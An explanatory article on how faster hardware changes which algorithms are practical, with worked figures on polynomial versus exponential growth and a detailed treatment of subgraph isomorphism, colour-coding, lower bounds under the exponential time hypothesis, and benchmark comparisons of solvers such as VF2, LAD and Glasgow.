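# How growth in computing power changes which algorithms are practical

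## What decides whether an algorithm is practical on a given computer?

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, usually written as a computer program. Running it takes some number of basic operations, such as additions and comparisons, and that number is the compute it uses. An algorithm is practical on a given computer if the machine can finish those operations in the time the user has. Faster machines therefore make more algorithms practical, but how much they help depends on how quickly the number of operations grows as the input gets larger. A computer that is a million times faster can handle a million times as much data with some algorithms, but only about twenty more items with others.

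### Problems, instances and running time

*Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979), a textbook on hard computational problems, distinguishes a problem from its instances. A problem is a general question with some values left open, and an instance fills them in. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and the open values are the cities and the distance between each pair. The book's four-city instance has only three different round trips, of lengths 27, 28 and 29, so it can be solved by trying them all. The same approach requires trying 181,440 trips for ten cities and about 6 × 10^16 for twenty.

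The running time of an algorithm is the number of operations it needs, as a function of the input size n. Formally, n is the length of the written description of the instance, though people usually count cities or records instead. Comparing every record in a list with every other record takes roughly n^2 operations, so doubling the length of the list quadruples the work. Running time that grows like a fixed power of n is called polynomial. An algorithm that examines every possible selection from n objects takes exponential time, because there are 2^n selections and each extra object doubles the work. Garey and Johnson calculate that, at a million operations a second, an n^3 algorithm finishes an input of size 60 in about a fifth of a second, while a 2^n algorithm takes 366 centuries.

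The distinction between polynomial-time and slower algorithms holds across different types of computer. The realistic models of computation that Garey and Johnson discuss can all simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time on one also takes polynomial time on the rest.

For many problems, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm or proved that none exists. The best known are the NP-complete problems. One is the travelling salesman problem in its yes-or-no form, which is to decide whether there is a round trip through a given set of cities no longer than a given length. A proposed trip is easy to check by adding up its distances, but finding one seems to be hard. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability (deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula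 true) would give one for every yes-or-no problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Richard Karp showed a year later that the same holds for many other familiar problems, including the travelling salesman problem. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them, and most researchers suspect that none exists. Subgraph isomorphism, the search for a copy of one network inside another, is also NP-complete.

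All of this concerns the worst case, the time an algorithm needs on the hardest instance of each size. Typical instances can be much easier. *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that quicksort usually sorts a list faster than merge sort, even though quicksort can need n^2 operations on an unlucky input and merge sort never needs more than about n log n. The gap between worst-case and typical running times can be far wider. The simplex method, a standard tool for planning problems with linear constraints, takes exponential time in the worst case but has run quickly in practice for decades. The largest travelling salesman instance that the essay lists as solved has 85,900 cities, far too many to solve by trying every route.

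Garey and Johnson thought exponential algorithms that run quickly in practice were "quite rare", and knew of no way to predict which ones would. The first claim is dated, because programs for satisfiability, an NP-complete problem, are now used routinely in computer security and theorem proving. But users can still learn little from NP-completeness alone about how hard a particular instance is.

### How far computing power has grown

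The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *The Progress of Computing* (2002) that computer power grew by close to 50% a year between 1940 and 2002, a total increase of tens of billions of times. It had grown perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) use the long-run rule of thumb that the performance a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which amounts to about a millionfold increase over forty years. They measure performance in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, where each operation is a single step of arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts.

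Recent chips have kept roughly to this rate. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the world's AI computing. Between 2007 and 2025, these chips' peak performance per dollar, not adjusted for inflation, rose by 31% a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 41% a year for less precise 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every two to two and a half years. Progress in computing as a whole may have been a little weaker. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

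The largest calculations have grown much faster than chips have improved. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of statistics from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has increased fivefold each year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of this growth came from higher spending. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023, and these two rates multiply to just over fivefold a year. The periods don't match exactly, but better chips alone would clearly have delivered only a small part of the increase.

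### What a faster machine buys

Suppose an algorithm needs n^c operations for an input of size n, and the largest input that the present machine can finish in an hour has size N. The machine therefore performs N^c operations in an hour. A machine k times faster performs k × N^c, so the largest input it can finish, M, satisfies

M^c = k × N^c, which gives M = k^(1/c) × N.

The faster machine multiplies the solvable size. A higher power c makes the multiplier smaller, but it is still a multiplier. Now suppose the algorithm needs b^n operations instead. Then

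b^M = k × b^N, which gives M = N + log k / log b.

Here the faster machine only adds to the solvable size, by the same amount whether N was 30 or 3,000. For a machine one million times faster, the two formulas give these results.

| Operations needed | Effect on solvable size | If the old limit was 100, the new limit is about |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 times the size | 100,000,000 |
| n^2 | 1,000 times the size | 100,000 |
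| n^3 | 100 times the size | 10,000 |
| n^5 | about 16 times the size | 1,585 |
| 1.01^n | about 1,390 more | 1,490 |
| 1.3^n | about 53 more | 153 |
| 2^n | about 20 more | 120 |

Garey and Johnson's classic table shows how much the largest problem an algorithm can solve in a given time grows on machines 100 and 1,000 times faster. A thousandfold gain in speed adds about 10 to the solvable size for a 2^n algorithm and almost quadruples it for an n^5 algorithm.

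The rows for n^5 and 1.01^n are nearly the same. Over a limited range, an exponential with a small base can resemble a polynomial, and a user with inputs of a few hundred items might never notice the difference. A second millionfold gain in computing power would raise the n^5 algorithm's limit from about 1,600 to about 25,000, but the 1.01^n algorithm's limit only from about 1,500 to about 2,900. A small base delays an exponential's rapid growth but doesn't prevent it. University of Victoria's *Understanding Time Complexity*, a teaching page, illustrates this with population growth of 1.5% a year, which multiplies the population by 2.9 million in a thousand years.

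The same formulas show how much a better algorithm helps. With a budget of T operations, a b^n algorithm can handle inputs up to size log T / log b. This size grows only logarithmically with hardware speed, while lowering b multiplies it. With one trillion operations, a 2^n algorithm can handle inputs up to about size 40, and a 1.3^n algorithm up to about 105. To reach 105, the 2^n algorithm would need a machine 2^65 (nearly 4 × 10^19) times faster, which would take about 130 years if performance kept doubling every two years. The better algorithm also benefits more from later hardware, since each millionfold speedup adds 53 to the solvable size instead of 20.

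Sometimes a better algorithm removes the exponential altogether. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, give the example of building an optimal binary search tree, which lets a program look up stored items with as few comparisons as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one that takes time proportional to n^3, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced this to about n log n. Sherry and Thompson write that such a change transforms a problem "in a way that no amount of hardware improvement can". Nobody has done this for NP-complete problems, where lowering b is often the best an algorithm designer can hope for in the worst case.

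### When the data grow too

People tend to buy faster computers because they have more data, and even polynomial algorithms can then take longer than they did on the old machine. Chalmers' *Growth rates*, a chapter of a course on data structures, describes a user who moves to a machine ten times faster and expects to sort 100,000 records in the time that 10,000 used to take. This works only if the running time is linear, meaning proportional to the number of records, n. With a quadratic method, which takes n^2 operations, ten times the data means a hundred times the work, so the new machine takes ten times as long as the old one did.

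If the data grow by a factor m and the computer's speed by a factor k, an n^c algorithm takes m^c / k times as long as before. If both factors are 1,000, a linear method takes as long as before, and an n log n method that goes from a million records to a billion takes one and a half times as long. A quadratic method takes 1,000 times as long, so a one-minute job takes almost 17 hours. With a cubic method, a one-minute job takes nearly two years. For the quadratic job to still finish in one minute on the faster machine, the data could grow by a factor of only about 32.

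A better algorithm also becomes more valuable as datasets grow, whereas a faster processor gives the same speed-up at every size. Sherry and Thompson illustrate this with nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one. The best algorithm improves on the first one about 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million. As large datasets become more common, the case for seeking algorithms whose running time grows more slowly is therefore at least as strong as the case for buying hardware.

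### What operation counts leave out

Formulas such as n^2 leave out constant factors. An algorithm that needs 1,000 × n operations does more work than one that needs n^2 on every input smaller than 1,000, and the input size at which one method overtakes another (the crossover point) can lie well outside the range used in practice. Even an exponential method can be faster on small inputs: 2^n is smaller than n^5 at n = 20. For multiplying large matrices, the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors have the best growth rates, but their constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation. Such large constants seem to be unusual. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed full operation counts for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families they studied and found that the constants had not grown systematically. They add that the algorithms they could not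 reconstruct may well be the ones with large constants.

Memory is a more general problem. A processor can only work on data that have reached it, and the speed at which memory delivers data has improved far less than the speed of arithmetic. Over the 18 years of data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory bandwidth per dollar rose by about 8% a year, or roughly fourfold in total, while arithmetic per dollar rose by 31% to 41% a year, or between 130-fold and 470-fold in total. An algorithm that does a lot of work on each number it fetches gets most of the benefit of a new chip. One that jumps around a large network, doing almost no work on the data it fetches at each point, gets a gain closer to fourfold. Memory capacity can also run out. A method that stores one number for every pair among a million items must store 10^12 numbers, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each.

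Much of the recent growth in operations per second comes from parallelism, or doing many operations at once. A GPU applies the same instruction to many pieces of data in each clock cycle, which suits matrix multiplication very well but does little for a calculation in which each step has to wait for the result of the one before. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of extra processors will make the program more than ten times faster. For such a program, the k in the formulas above is much smaller than the one on the chip's specification sheet. Epoch AI, whose price figures rest on theoretical peak speeds, similarly warns that real performance per dollar can differ substantially on a particular workload.

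Finally, practicality depends on how long the user will wait. Waiting a year instead of a second is worth as much as a machine 31 million times faster. A table from the University of Maryland gives the results for a computer that performs a billion operations a second. The longer wait raises the solvable size from about 32,000 to 180 million with a quadratic algorithm, and from 30 to 55 with a 2^n algorithm. A mathematician may be willing to leave a program running for a month, but a driver who wants directions won't wait that long and will happily take a route slightly longer than the best one. Many hard problems become manageable if the user accepts a solution that is close to the best. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2007 there was a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world whose length was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

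## What does a much faster computer buy for subgraph isomorphism?

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. Subgraph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether a copy of one graph, the pattern, occurs inside another, the target. A faster computer can search much larger targets if the pattern stays small. But with the simplest method, making the machine a billion times faster adds only about four vertices to the largest pattern it can find in a 150-vertex target.

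### A small example

In a small example, the target graph has five vertices, A to E, and six edges: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A, A–C and D–E. It forms a square with one diagonal and an extra edge from corner D to E. The pattern is a plain square with corners 1, 2, 3 and 4. Placing 1 on A, 2 on B, 3 on C and 4 on D puts every edge of the pattern on an edge of the target, so the target contains the square.

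But the target also has the diagonal A–C, and the pattern has no edge between 1 and 3. The non-induced version of the problem allows such extra edges, and the induced version forbids them. No other four vertices can match the pattern, because E has only one edge and every corner of a square needs two. So the target contains the pattern in the non-induced version but not in the induced version.

*When Subgraph Isomorphism is Really Hard* (McCreesh, Prosser and colleagues, 2018) gives the general definitions. A non-induced subgraph isomorphism maps each pattern vertex to a different target vertex so that adjacent vertices (those joined by an edge) stay adjacent. An induced one must also keep non-adjacent vertices non-adjacent.

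Chemists use subgraph isomorphism to search collections of molecules for a particular arrangement of atoms, with atoms as vertices and bonds as edges. Circuit designers use it to find known components inside a larger circuit. A graph database stores many target graphs and returns every one that contains the user's pattern. In these applications the vertices often carry labels, such as the name of a chemical element, and a pattern vertex can match only a target vertex with the same label.

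Compilers for quantum computers use subgraph isomorphism to lay out a circuit on a chip. The pattern has a vertex for each quantum bit in the program and an edge between any two that must interact. The target shows which quantum bits on the chip can interact directly. A copy of the pattern in the target gives a layout that needs no extra operations to move data. The layout can leave connections on the chip unused, so this is the non-induced problem.

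### Why the problem is NP-complete

A proposed solution is easy to check. For a pattern with 20 vertices, a program only has to compare the 190 pairs of vertices with the corresponding pairs in the target.

We can show that finding a solution is hard by showing that a fast algorithm for subgraph isomorphism would also solve a problem already known to be NP-complete, usually the clique problem. A clique is a set of vertices that are all adjacent to one another, and the problem is to decide whether a graph has a clique of a given size. For example, to find out whether a network of 150 people includes 20 who all know one another, we can use the network as the target and a graph of 20 vertices with all 190 possible edges as the pattern. The target contains a copy of the pattern exactly when the network contains such a group.

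Finding a clique is subgraph isomorphism with a complete graph as the pattern. That pattern is quick to write down, so a polynomial-time algorithm for subgraph isomorphism would give one for clique, which Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. The argument covers both the induced and the non-induced version, because every two vertices in the pattern are adjacent and its copy therefore cannot have extra edges.

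Other hard problems are also special cases of subgraph isomorphism. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip along a graph's edges that visits every vertex exactly once, amounts to finding a ring with as many vertices as the target. *The Hardness of Subgraph Isomorphism* (Cygan, Pachocki and Socała, 2015) also lists three-colouring, the problem of giving each vertex one of three colours so that adjacent vertices differ. A graph with n vertices has such a colouring exactly when it fits inside a target made of three groups of n vertices, where every two vertices in different groups are joined and no two in the same group are.

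### Trying every assignment

The simplest algorithm tries every way of placing the pattern's vertices on the target's. With a 150-vertex target, the first pattern vertex can go in 150 places, the second in the remaining 149, and so on. A six-vertex pattern therefore has 150 × 149 × 148 × 147 × 146 × 145 possible assignments, or about 10^13. The table shows how long it takes to check them all on a machine that does a billion (10^9) checks a second and on one a billion times faster.

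| Pattern vertices | Assignments | Time at 10^9 checks a second | Time at 10^18 checks a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 2.9 hours | 10 microseconds |
| 7 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 17 days | 1.5 milliseconds |
| 8 | 2.1 × 10^17 | 6.7 years | 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10^21 | 134,000 years | 71 minutes |
| 11 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 19 million years | 6.9 days |
| 20 | 8.8 × 10^42 | 2.8 × 10^26 years | 2.8 × 10^17 years |

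In one day, a user can search for patterns of up to six vertices on the slower machine and up to ten on the faster one, so the billionfold speed-up adds four vertices. Any exponential algorithm gains additively from a faster machine, but the base here is unusually large, with each extra pattern vertex multiplying the work by about 145. If performance doubles every two years, it takes about 14 years to add one vertex. For a target graph of 10,000 vertices, it takes about 27 years, and the billionfold speed-up adds only two.

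Brute force shows what hardware alone can do, but real programs avoid most of this work. They can abandon an assignment as soon as two placed vertices lack an edge the pattern requires, and the best solvers have much stronger ways to shorten the search.

### Fixed patterns and growing patterns

A pattern with k vertices has at most n^k possible assignments in a target with n vertices. If the pattern is fixed, k is a constant and the running time is polynomial in n. Faster machines therefore help a great deal when chemists search ever larger molecules for the same small group of atoms. The next table gives the largest target that brute force can search completely in one day.

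| Pattern vertices | Largest target at 10^9 checks a second | Largest target at 10^18 checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44,000 vertices | 44 million vertices |
| 6 | 212 vertices | 6,650 vertices |
| 10 | 29 vertices | 201 vertices |

The faster machine can handle a target 1,000 times as large when the pattern is a triangle, but only about seven times as large when the pattern has ten vertices. The running time is polynomial in both cases, but the larger pattern's exponent of ten limits how much the target can grow.

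Better algorithms can lower the exponent for some patterns, though probably not for all. *Tight Lower Bounds on Graph Embedding Problems* (Cygan, Fomin and colleagues, 2016) cites a result by Chen and colleagues that limits the improvement for cliques. If the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption explained below, is true, every algorithm that finds cliques of k vertices needs an exponent that grows in proportion to k. For example, an algorithm might run in n^(k/2) time, but not in n^√k.

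Running time rises much faster if the pattern grows along with the target. When both have n vertices, brute force has to try n! = n × (n − 1) × ... × 1 assignments. In one day, the slower machine can handle 16 vertices and the faster one 23. The gains also shrink as the graphs get larger, because going from n − 1 vertices to n multiplies the work by n, so a machine that can just handle 999 vertices would have to be 1,000 times faster to handle 1,000.

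### Paths, trees and colour-coding

Cliques are the hardest patterns for this kind of search, and paths are among the easiest. A path of k vertices is a chain in which each vertex is adjacent to the next and no vertex appears twice. Long paths are difficult to find because of the ban on repeats. A program that extends paths one vertex at a time has to record which vertices each path has already used, and there are about 10^15 ways of choosing ten vertices from 150.

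*Color-coding* (Alon, Yuster and Zwick, 1995) describes a way to avoid storing these sets of vertices. The algorithm gives each vertex of the target one of k colours at random, then looks only for "colourful" paths, whose k vertices all have different colours. A colourful path cannot visit a vertex twice, because that would repeat a colour. The program therefore needs to store only the colours that a path has used, and ten colours have 1,024 possible sets.

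For each vertex, the program keeps a list of the colour sets of the colourful paths that end there. At the start, each list contains only the vertex's own colour. In each round, the program goes through the edges, and whenever an edge leads from the end of a path to a vertex whose colour is not in the path's set, it adds the enlarged set to that vertex's list. If a thousand paths reach the same vertex with the colours red, blue and green, they take up one entry. The program can merge them because any colourful continuation of one is also a colourful continuation of the others. After k − 1 rounds, any vertex whose list contains a set of k colours is the end of a colourful path of k vertices.

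A random colouring usually gives two vertices of the wanted path the same colour, and the program then misses the path. The k vertices can be coloured in k^k ways, and k! of these give every vertex a different colour, so the chance of success is k!/k^k. This is always greater than e^−k, where e is about 2.718. For ten vertices the chance is about one in 2,756, so the program needs about 2,756 random colourings on average to find a path that exists.

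Each colouring takes at most about 114 million steps, because a 150-vertex target has at most 11,175 edges and the algorithm goes through them in both directions for all the colour sets. All 2,756 colourings take about 3 × 10^11 steps, or five minutes at a billion steps a second. Trying every assignment on the same machine would take 134,000 years.

Random colouring can miss a path that exists. The chance of this is about 37% after 2,756 colourings and about one in 22,000 after ten times as many. Alon and colleagues also give a version that always finds a path if there is one. It replaces the random colourings with a constructed list in which, for every set of k vertices, at least one colouring gives them all different colours. This version takes about log n times as long.

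A faster machine helps more with colour-coding, because each additional vertex on the path multiplies the work by between five and six instead of about 145. By the same step count, a day is enough on average to find paths of 13 vertices on the slower machine and 25 on the faster one, so the billionfold speed-up adds 12 vertices instead of four. The slower machine with colour-coding also finds longer paths than the faster machine with brute force, which reaches only ten vertices. When the length of the path is fixed, the running time is proportional to the number of edges in the target, so a machine 1,000 times faster can search a target with 1,000 times as many edges in the same time.

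The method extends from paths to trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. The program removes an edge of the pattern, which splits it into two smaller trees, and finds the colour sets of both. It then joins a copy of one to a copy of the other if they share no colours and an edge of the target connects them in the right place.

For other patterns, the running time depends on tree-width, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Trees have tree-width 1, rings have 2 and a clique of k vertices has k − 1. Finding a pattern of tree-width t takes time proportional to n^(t+1), multiplied by a factor that is exponential in k. For a clique, t + 1 equals k, so colour-coding has no advantage over brute force. *Space Efficient Algorithms for Parameterised Problems* (2025) also gives cliques as the example of a pattern for which colour-coding may not be efficient.

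Many useful patterns are much closer to trees than to cliques. Slusallek (2021) notes that graphs of low tree-width often arise from the structure of chemical compounds, the control flow of programs and the grammar of sentences. But another limitation of colour-coding is that it only finds non-induced copies. The colour sets do not show which vertices a path has visited, so the program cannot check those vertices for forbidden edges.

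*Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (2026) describes colour-coding as widely used to find many kinds of small structure. Researchers also use it to estimate how often small patterns occur in a large graph. *Counting HyperGraphlets via Color Coding* (2026) examines this use for hypergraphs, where one edge can join many vertices. If a popular conjecture is true, the standard method needs time that grows with the square of the number of vertices in an edge, so a few very large edges can take up most of the running time.

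### A lower bound for the general problem

Colour-coding gives fast algorithms for special patterns. For arbitrary patterns that can be as large as the target, there is strong evidence that no algorithm can do much better than brute force in the worst case. This evidence depends on the exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane proposed in 2001.

The hypothesis concerns the satisfiability problem for logical formulas built from clauses of three variables each. Trying every combination of true and false for N variables takes 2^N steps, and better algorithms reduce the base below 2. The hypothesis is that for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm solves every such formula in 2^(cN) steps, so the base cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. This is a stronger assumption than the usual one that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, because an algorithm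 that took 2^√N steps would refute the hypothesis without being polynomial. Nobody has proved the hypothesis, but researchers have used it to derive many other lower bounds.

Clique and Hamiltonian cycle can both be solved in c^n steps, where c is a constant and n is the number of vertices. All the vertices of a clique play the same role, so a program only has to decide which vertices to include, and there are 2^n possible choices. For a Hamiltonian cycle, a program only has to store which vertices a partial path has visited and where it currently ends, because the order of the earlier visits doesn't affect what comes next. In a general pattern, every vertex may have a different role, so a program may have to work out where each pattern vertex goes, and there can be n! possibilities. This number grows roughly like 2^(n log n), which is faster than c^n for any constant c.

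Researchers had long asked whether subgraph isomorphism could be solved in c^n steps. Cygan and colleagues showed that it cannot be if the exponential time hypothesis is true. They translated formulas into graphs that are small compared with the number of variables. They sorted the clauses of a formula with N variables into about N/log N groups. Each group becomes a pattern vertex, and the possible true-or-false settings of its variables become target vertices. Placing a pattern vertex chooses a setting for its group, and the edges ensure that groups agree on shared variables and that every clause is true.

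One obstacle was that two groups may need the same setting, while two pattern vertices cannot share a target vertex. The solution is to make one copy of a target vertex for each group that uses the corresponding setting. The number of groups using each setting isn't known in advance, so every possible combination of numbers has to be tried, but there are few enough combinations that the argument still holds. Because the graphs are so small, a c^n algorithm for subgraph isomorphism would solve the original formulas faster than is possible under the hypothesis.

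This construction used colours on the vertices and edges, and removing them made the graphs somewhat larger. The resulting bound excluded any algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n√(log n), where n is the total number of vertices in both graphs. Later that year, Fomin, Golovnev and colleagues raised the threshold from n√(log n) to n log n in *Tight Bounds for Subgraph Isomorphism and Graph Homomorphism* (2015). They proved a bound for a related problem in which several pattern vertices may share a target vertex, then extended it to subgraph isomorphism with the same guessing technique. Brute force takes 2 to a power proportional to n log n, so only the constant in the exponent remains to be improved.

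Faster hardware helps more with a 2^n algorithm than with an n! algorithm. In a day, a machine that does 10^9 steps a second can handle 46 vertices with a 2^n algorithm, and one that does 10^18 can handle 76, a gain of 30. With an n! algorithm, the gain is the seven vertices calculated above.

A smaller constant in the exponent could still be valuable. At n = 100, n^n is 10^200, while n^(n/10) is only 10^20, which the faster machine could finish in under two minutes. The bound excludes sufficiently small constants, but it doesn't rule out such improvements at practical sizes. It also leaves room for better algorithms when the pattern has few edges. If each pattern vertex has at most two edges, c^n steps are enough. Cygan and colleagues' 2016 paper listed as an open problem whether the same is true with at most three.

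Most importantly, the lower bound concerns the worst case. If the hypothesis is true, some pairs of graphs must be very hard, but the bound doesn't show how common such pairs are among molecules, circuits or database queries. McCreesh and colleagues report that modern programs easily solve many real instances with thousands of vertices, but that random instances with only 20 pattern vertices and 150 target vertices can be hard for them.

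## How do today's solvers handle graphs with thousands of vertices, and where do they fail?

A subgraph isomorphism solver avoids most of the work of brute force by tracking which target vertices each pattern vertex could still match. In molecules, circuits and other real graphs, each pattern vertex usually has few possible matches, and the best solvers handle patterns with hundreds of vertices and targets with up to ten thousand. Random graphs of certain densities give a solver much less information for ruling out matches, even when the graphs are small.

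### Ullmann's algorithm

A small example shows how the main solvers differ. The target has eight vertices, A to H, and seven edges: A–B, B–C, A–C, C–D, D–E, D–F and G–H. The pattern is a triangle with a tail, with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 1–4. The target's only triangle is ABC, and only C has a neighbour outside it. So 1 must map to C, 2 and 3 to A and B in either order, and 4 to D. Brute force might check all 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 assignments.

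Julian Ullmann's 1976 algorithm is a backtracking search, which places one pattern vertex at a time and undoes the last placement when it cannot continue. For each pattern vertex, it also keeps a list of candidate target vertices, now usually called the vertex's domain. A pattern vertex can only go on a target vertex with at least as many edges. Vertex 1 has three edges, so its domain is C and D. Vertices 2 and 3 have two each, so their domains are A, B, C and D. Vertex 4's domain includes every target vertex.

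The algorithm then removes candidates that lack a suitable neighbour. If vertex 4 were on G, vertex 1 would have to be on H, which is not in vertex 1's domain. This rules out G for vertex 4, and H for the same reason. The algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes, and runs it again after every placement. With 20 pattern vertices and 150 target vertices, it may recheck up to 3,000 pairs each time. With 500 pattern vertices and 10,000 target vertices, the number rises to five million.

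Ullmann's check considers each neighbour separately, so it misses some contradictions. It keeps D as a candidate for 1 because 2 and 3 could each go on C. The algorithm places 1 on D before finding that 2 and 3 both need C, and then has to backtrack.

### VF2

VF2, published by Cordella, Foggia, Sansone and Vento in 2004, stores no domains. After placing the first vertex, it extends the match only to neighbours of the vertices already placed. In the example, it never considers G or H for vertex 4 once it has placed vertex 1 on C or D.

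Before each placement, VF2 compares a few counts of unused neighbours. Suppose it has put 1 on D and now tries 2 on C. Because vertex 3 is unplaced and adjacent to both 1 and 2, C needs an unused neighbour that is also adjacent to D. It has none, so VF2 rejects C. It also rejects E and F because they have no unused neighbours, and then moves 1 to C, where the match succeeds.

These checks take little computation, and VF2's memory use grows in proportion to the number of vertices. But because VF2 checks only the vertices around the current match, it can miss an obvious problem elsewhere. McCreesh and colleagues give an example in which the pattern and the target each consist of a clique and one isolated vertex. The two isolated vertices have different labels, so no match is possible. VF2 first tries every way to match the cliques, which takes nearly a million recursive calls (each call is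 one step deeper into the search). A solver with domains finds at the start that the pattern's isolated vertex has no candidates.

The same group's VF3 (2017) has a better search order but supports only the induced version of the problem. In McCreesh and colleagues' tests, it did better than VF2 on some random graphs and worse on others.

### LAD and the Glasgow Subgraph Solver

Constraint programming is a general method for assigning values to variables so that the values obey certain rules. For subgraph isomorphism, the variables are the pattern vertices and the values are the target vertices. LAD, which Christine Solnon published in 2010, and the Glasgow Subgraph Solver, which McCreesh and Prosser introduced in 2015, both work this way.

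LAD checks whether all of a vertex's neighbours can be placed together. If 1 were on D, then 2, 3 and 4 would each need a different one of D's neighbours, C, E and F, but 2 and 3 both fit only on C. LAD therefore removes D from the domain of 1 before placing any vertex, and 1 has to go on C. Vertices 2 and 3 must then go on two neighbours of C that are adjacent to each other, which leaves A and B.

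Each pattern vertex needs a different place. Vertices 2 and 3 have only A and B as candidates, so they will use both, which leaves only D for vertex 4. This is called all-different reasoning, and here it completes the match without a wrong guess.

A test that needs less computation also removes D. The neighbours of vertex 1 have 2, 2 and 1 edges, while the neighbours of D have 3, 1 and 1. With both lists sorted from largest to smallest, each number in D's list must be at least as large as the number in the same position in vertex 1's list. D fails because its middle number is 1 and vertex 1's is 2. Glasgow also uses paths. For example, if two pattern vertices have a common neighbour, the target vertices they are matched to must have one too.

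Both solvers next place the vertex with the fewest remaining candidates, because a wrong choice there shows up soonest. Glasgow breaks ties by choosing the vertex with the most edges.

Stronger reasoning makes each search step take longer. On McCreesh and colleagues' small random graphs, VF2 made about 70,000 recursive calls a second and LAD about 1,000. Glasgow made about 300,000, so the time per step also depends heavily on how programmers implement the checks.

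### Learned dead ends, restarts and symmetry

A backtracking search can run into the same contradiction many times. Suppose a solver without LAD's neighbour check first places vertex 4 on E. Vertex 1 must then go on D, which fails because 2 and 3 both need C. This failure does not depend on vertex 4, so the solver can record that 1 never fits on D. When it next tries 4 on F, it can reject that choice at once.

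Researchers call such a record a nogood. The idea dates from 1977, but Arai, Fujiwara and Onizuka (2023), in *GuP*, found only a few earlier studies that stored nogoods for subgraph matching. Their solver attaches them to individual candidates and candidate edges. It also records which target vertices a candidate will need later. In the example, every match with vertex 1 on C uses A, so if vertex 4 is already on A, the solver can skip C for vertex 1. Arai and colleagues report that their solver finished queries that earlier methods could not finish in an hour.

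A poor early choice can also trap a search in a large region without solutions. Current versions of Glasgow therefore restart from time to time with different early choices, while keeping the dead ends they have recorded.

Symmetry can multiply the number of matches, which matters when a user wants all of them instead of just one. Vertices 2 and 3 in the example have the same neighbours apart from each other, so swapping them turns any match into another. In *Structural Equivalence in Subgraph Matching*, Yang, Ge and colleagues (2023) describe a network of biochemical reactions with 11 such interchangeable pairs, so each match yields 2^11 = 2,048 matches by swapping alone. They adapted Glasgow to search for one match from each group related by swaps and generate the others afterwards.

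### Comparisons on the same hardware

Running different solvers on the same computer separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the machine. McCreesh and colleagues did this with 1,000 labelled instances loosely modelled on molecules, with 20 pattern vertices and 100 target vertices. LAD and Glasgow solved every instance in under ten milliseconds. VF2 failed to solve 352 of them in 1,000 seconds.

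On those 352 instances, the better algorithms were at least 100,000 times faster. If hardware performance doubles every two years, it takes about 33 years to improve by that much. But the researchers chose the instances to expose VF2's weaknesses, so the result doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

Simpler algorithms can win on easier instances. *Deep Analysis on Subgraph Isomorphism* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) rewrote seven algorithms in one programming language and ran them on one platform, to remove differences in programming skill and compiler settings. It did not include LAD or Glasgow. No algorithm was best on every test, but VF3, QuickSI and DAF did best overall. VF3 and QuickSI do little preparation, while several newer algorithms spent more time on heavier filtering than it saved in the search. The paper also found that one of VF3's pruning rules is valid only for the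 induced version of the problem, and that another published method, BoostISO, sometimes gave wrong answers.

More recently, Gipson (2026) tested their own new solver against VF2, LAD, Glasgow and the 2025 solver FASTiso in the preprint *Subgraph Isomorphism, Integer Linear Programming, and Lattices*. The table gives some of the running times, in seconds.

| Instance | VF2 | LAD | Glasgow | FASTiso | Gipson's solver |
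|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 30 vertices in 150, match exists | 89.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 5.43 |
| Standard benchmark, 75 vertices in 100, no match | over 21,600 | over 21,600 | over 21,600 | 0.06 | 3.32 |
| Separate pieces with three edges at every vertex, 100 vertices, no match | 228.07 | 3,221.78 | 0.01 | 25.62 | 1.89 |
| Knight's tour, 8 × 8 board with 10 holes, match exists | over 21,600 | 0.02 | over 21,600 | 4.30 | 0.48 |
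| Knight's tour, 10 × 10 board with 20 holes, no match | over 21,600 | over 21,600 | over 21,600 | over 21,600 | 0.83 |

On the random instance, Glasgow was about 3,000 times faster than VF2, a speedup that would take about 23 years of hardware progress at the same rate. LAD also beat VF2 on that instance, but it was 14 times slower than VF2 on the instance made of separate pieces. Glasgow solved that one in a hundredth of a second but failed on both knight's tours.

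The instances made of separate pieces also show how little a faster machine would help VF2. It took 3.88 seconds with 80 vertices, 28.45 with 90 and 228.07 with 100, so each additional ten vertices multiplied the time by seven or eight. At that rate, VF2 on a machine 1,000 times faster could handle only about 34 more vertices in the same time. Glasgow took 0.01 seconds at all three sizes.

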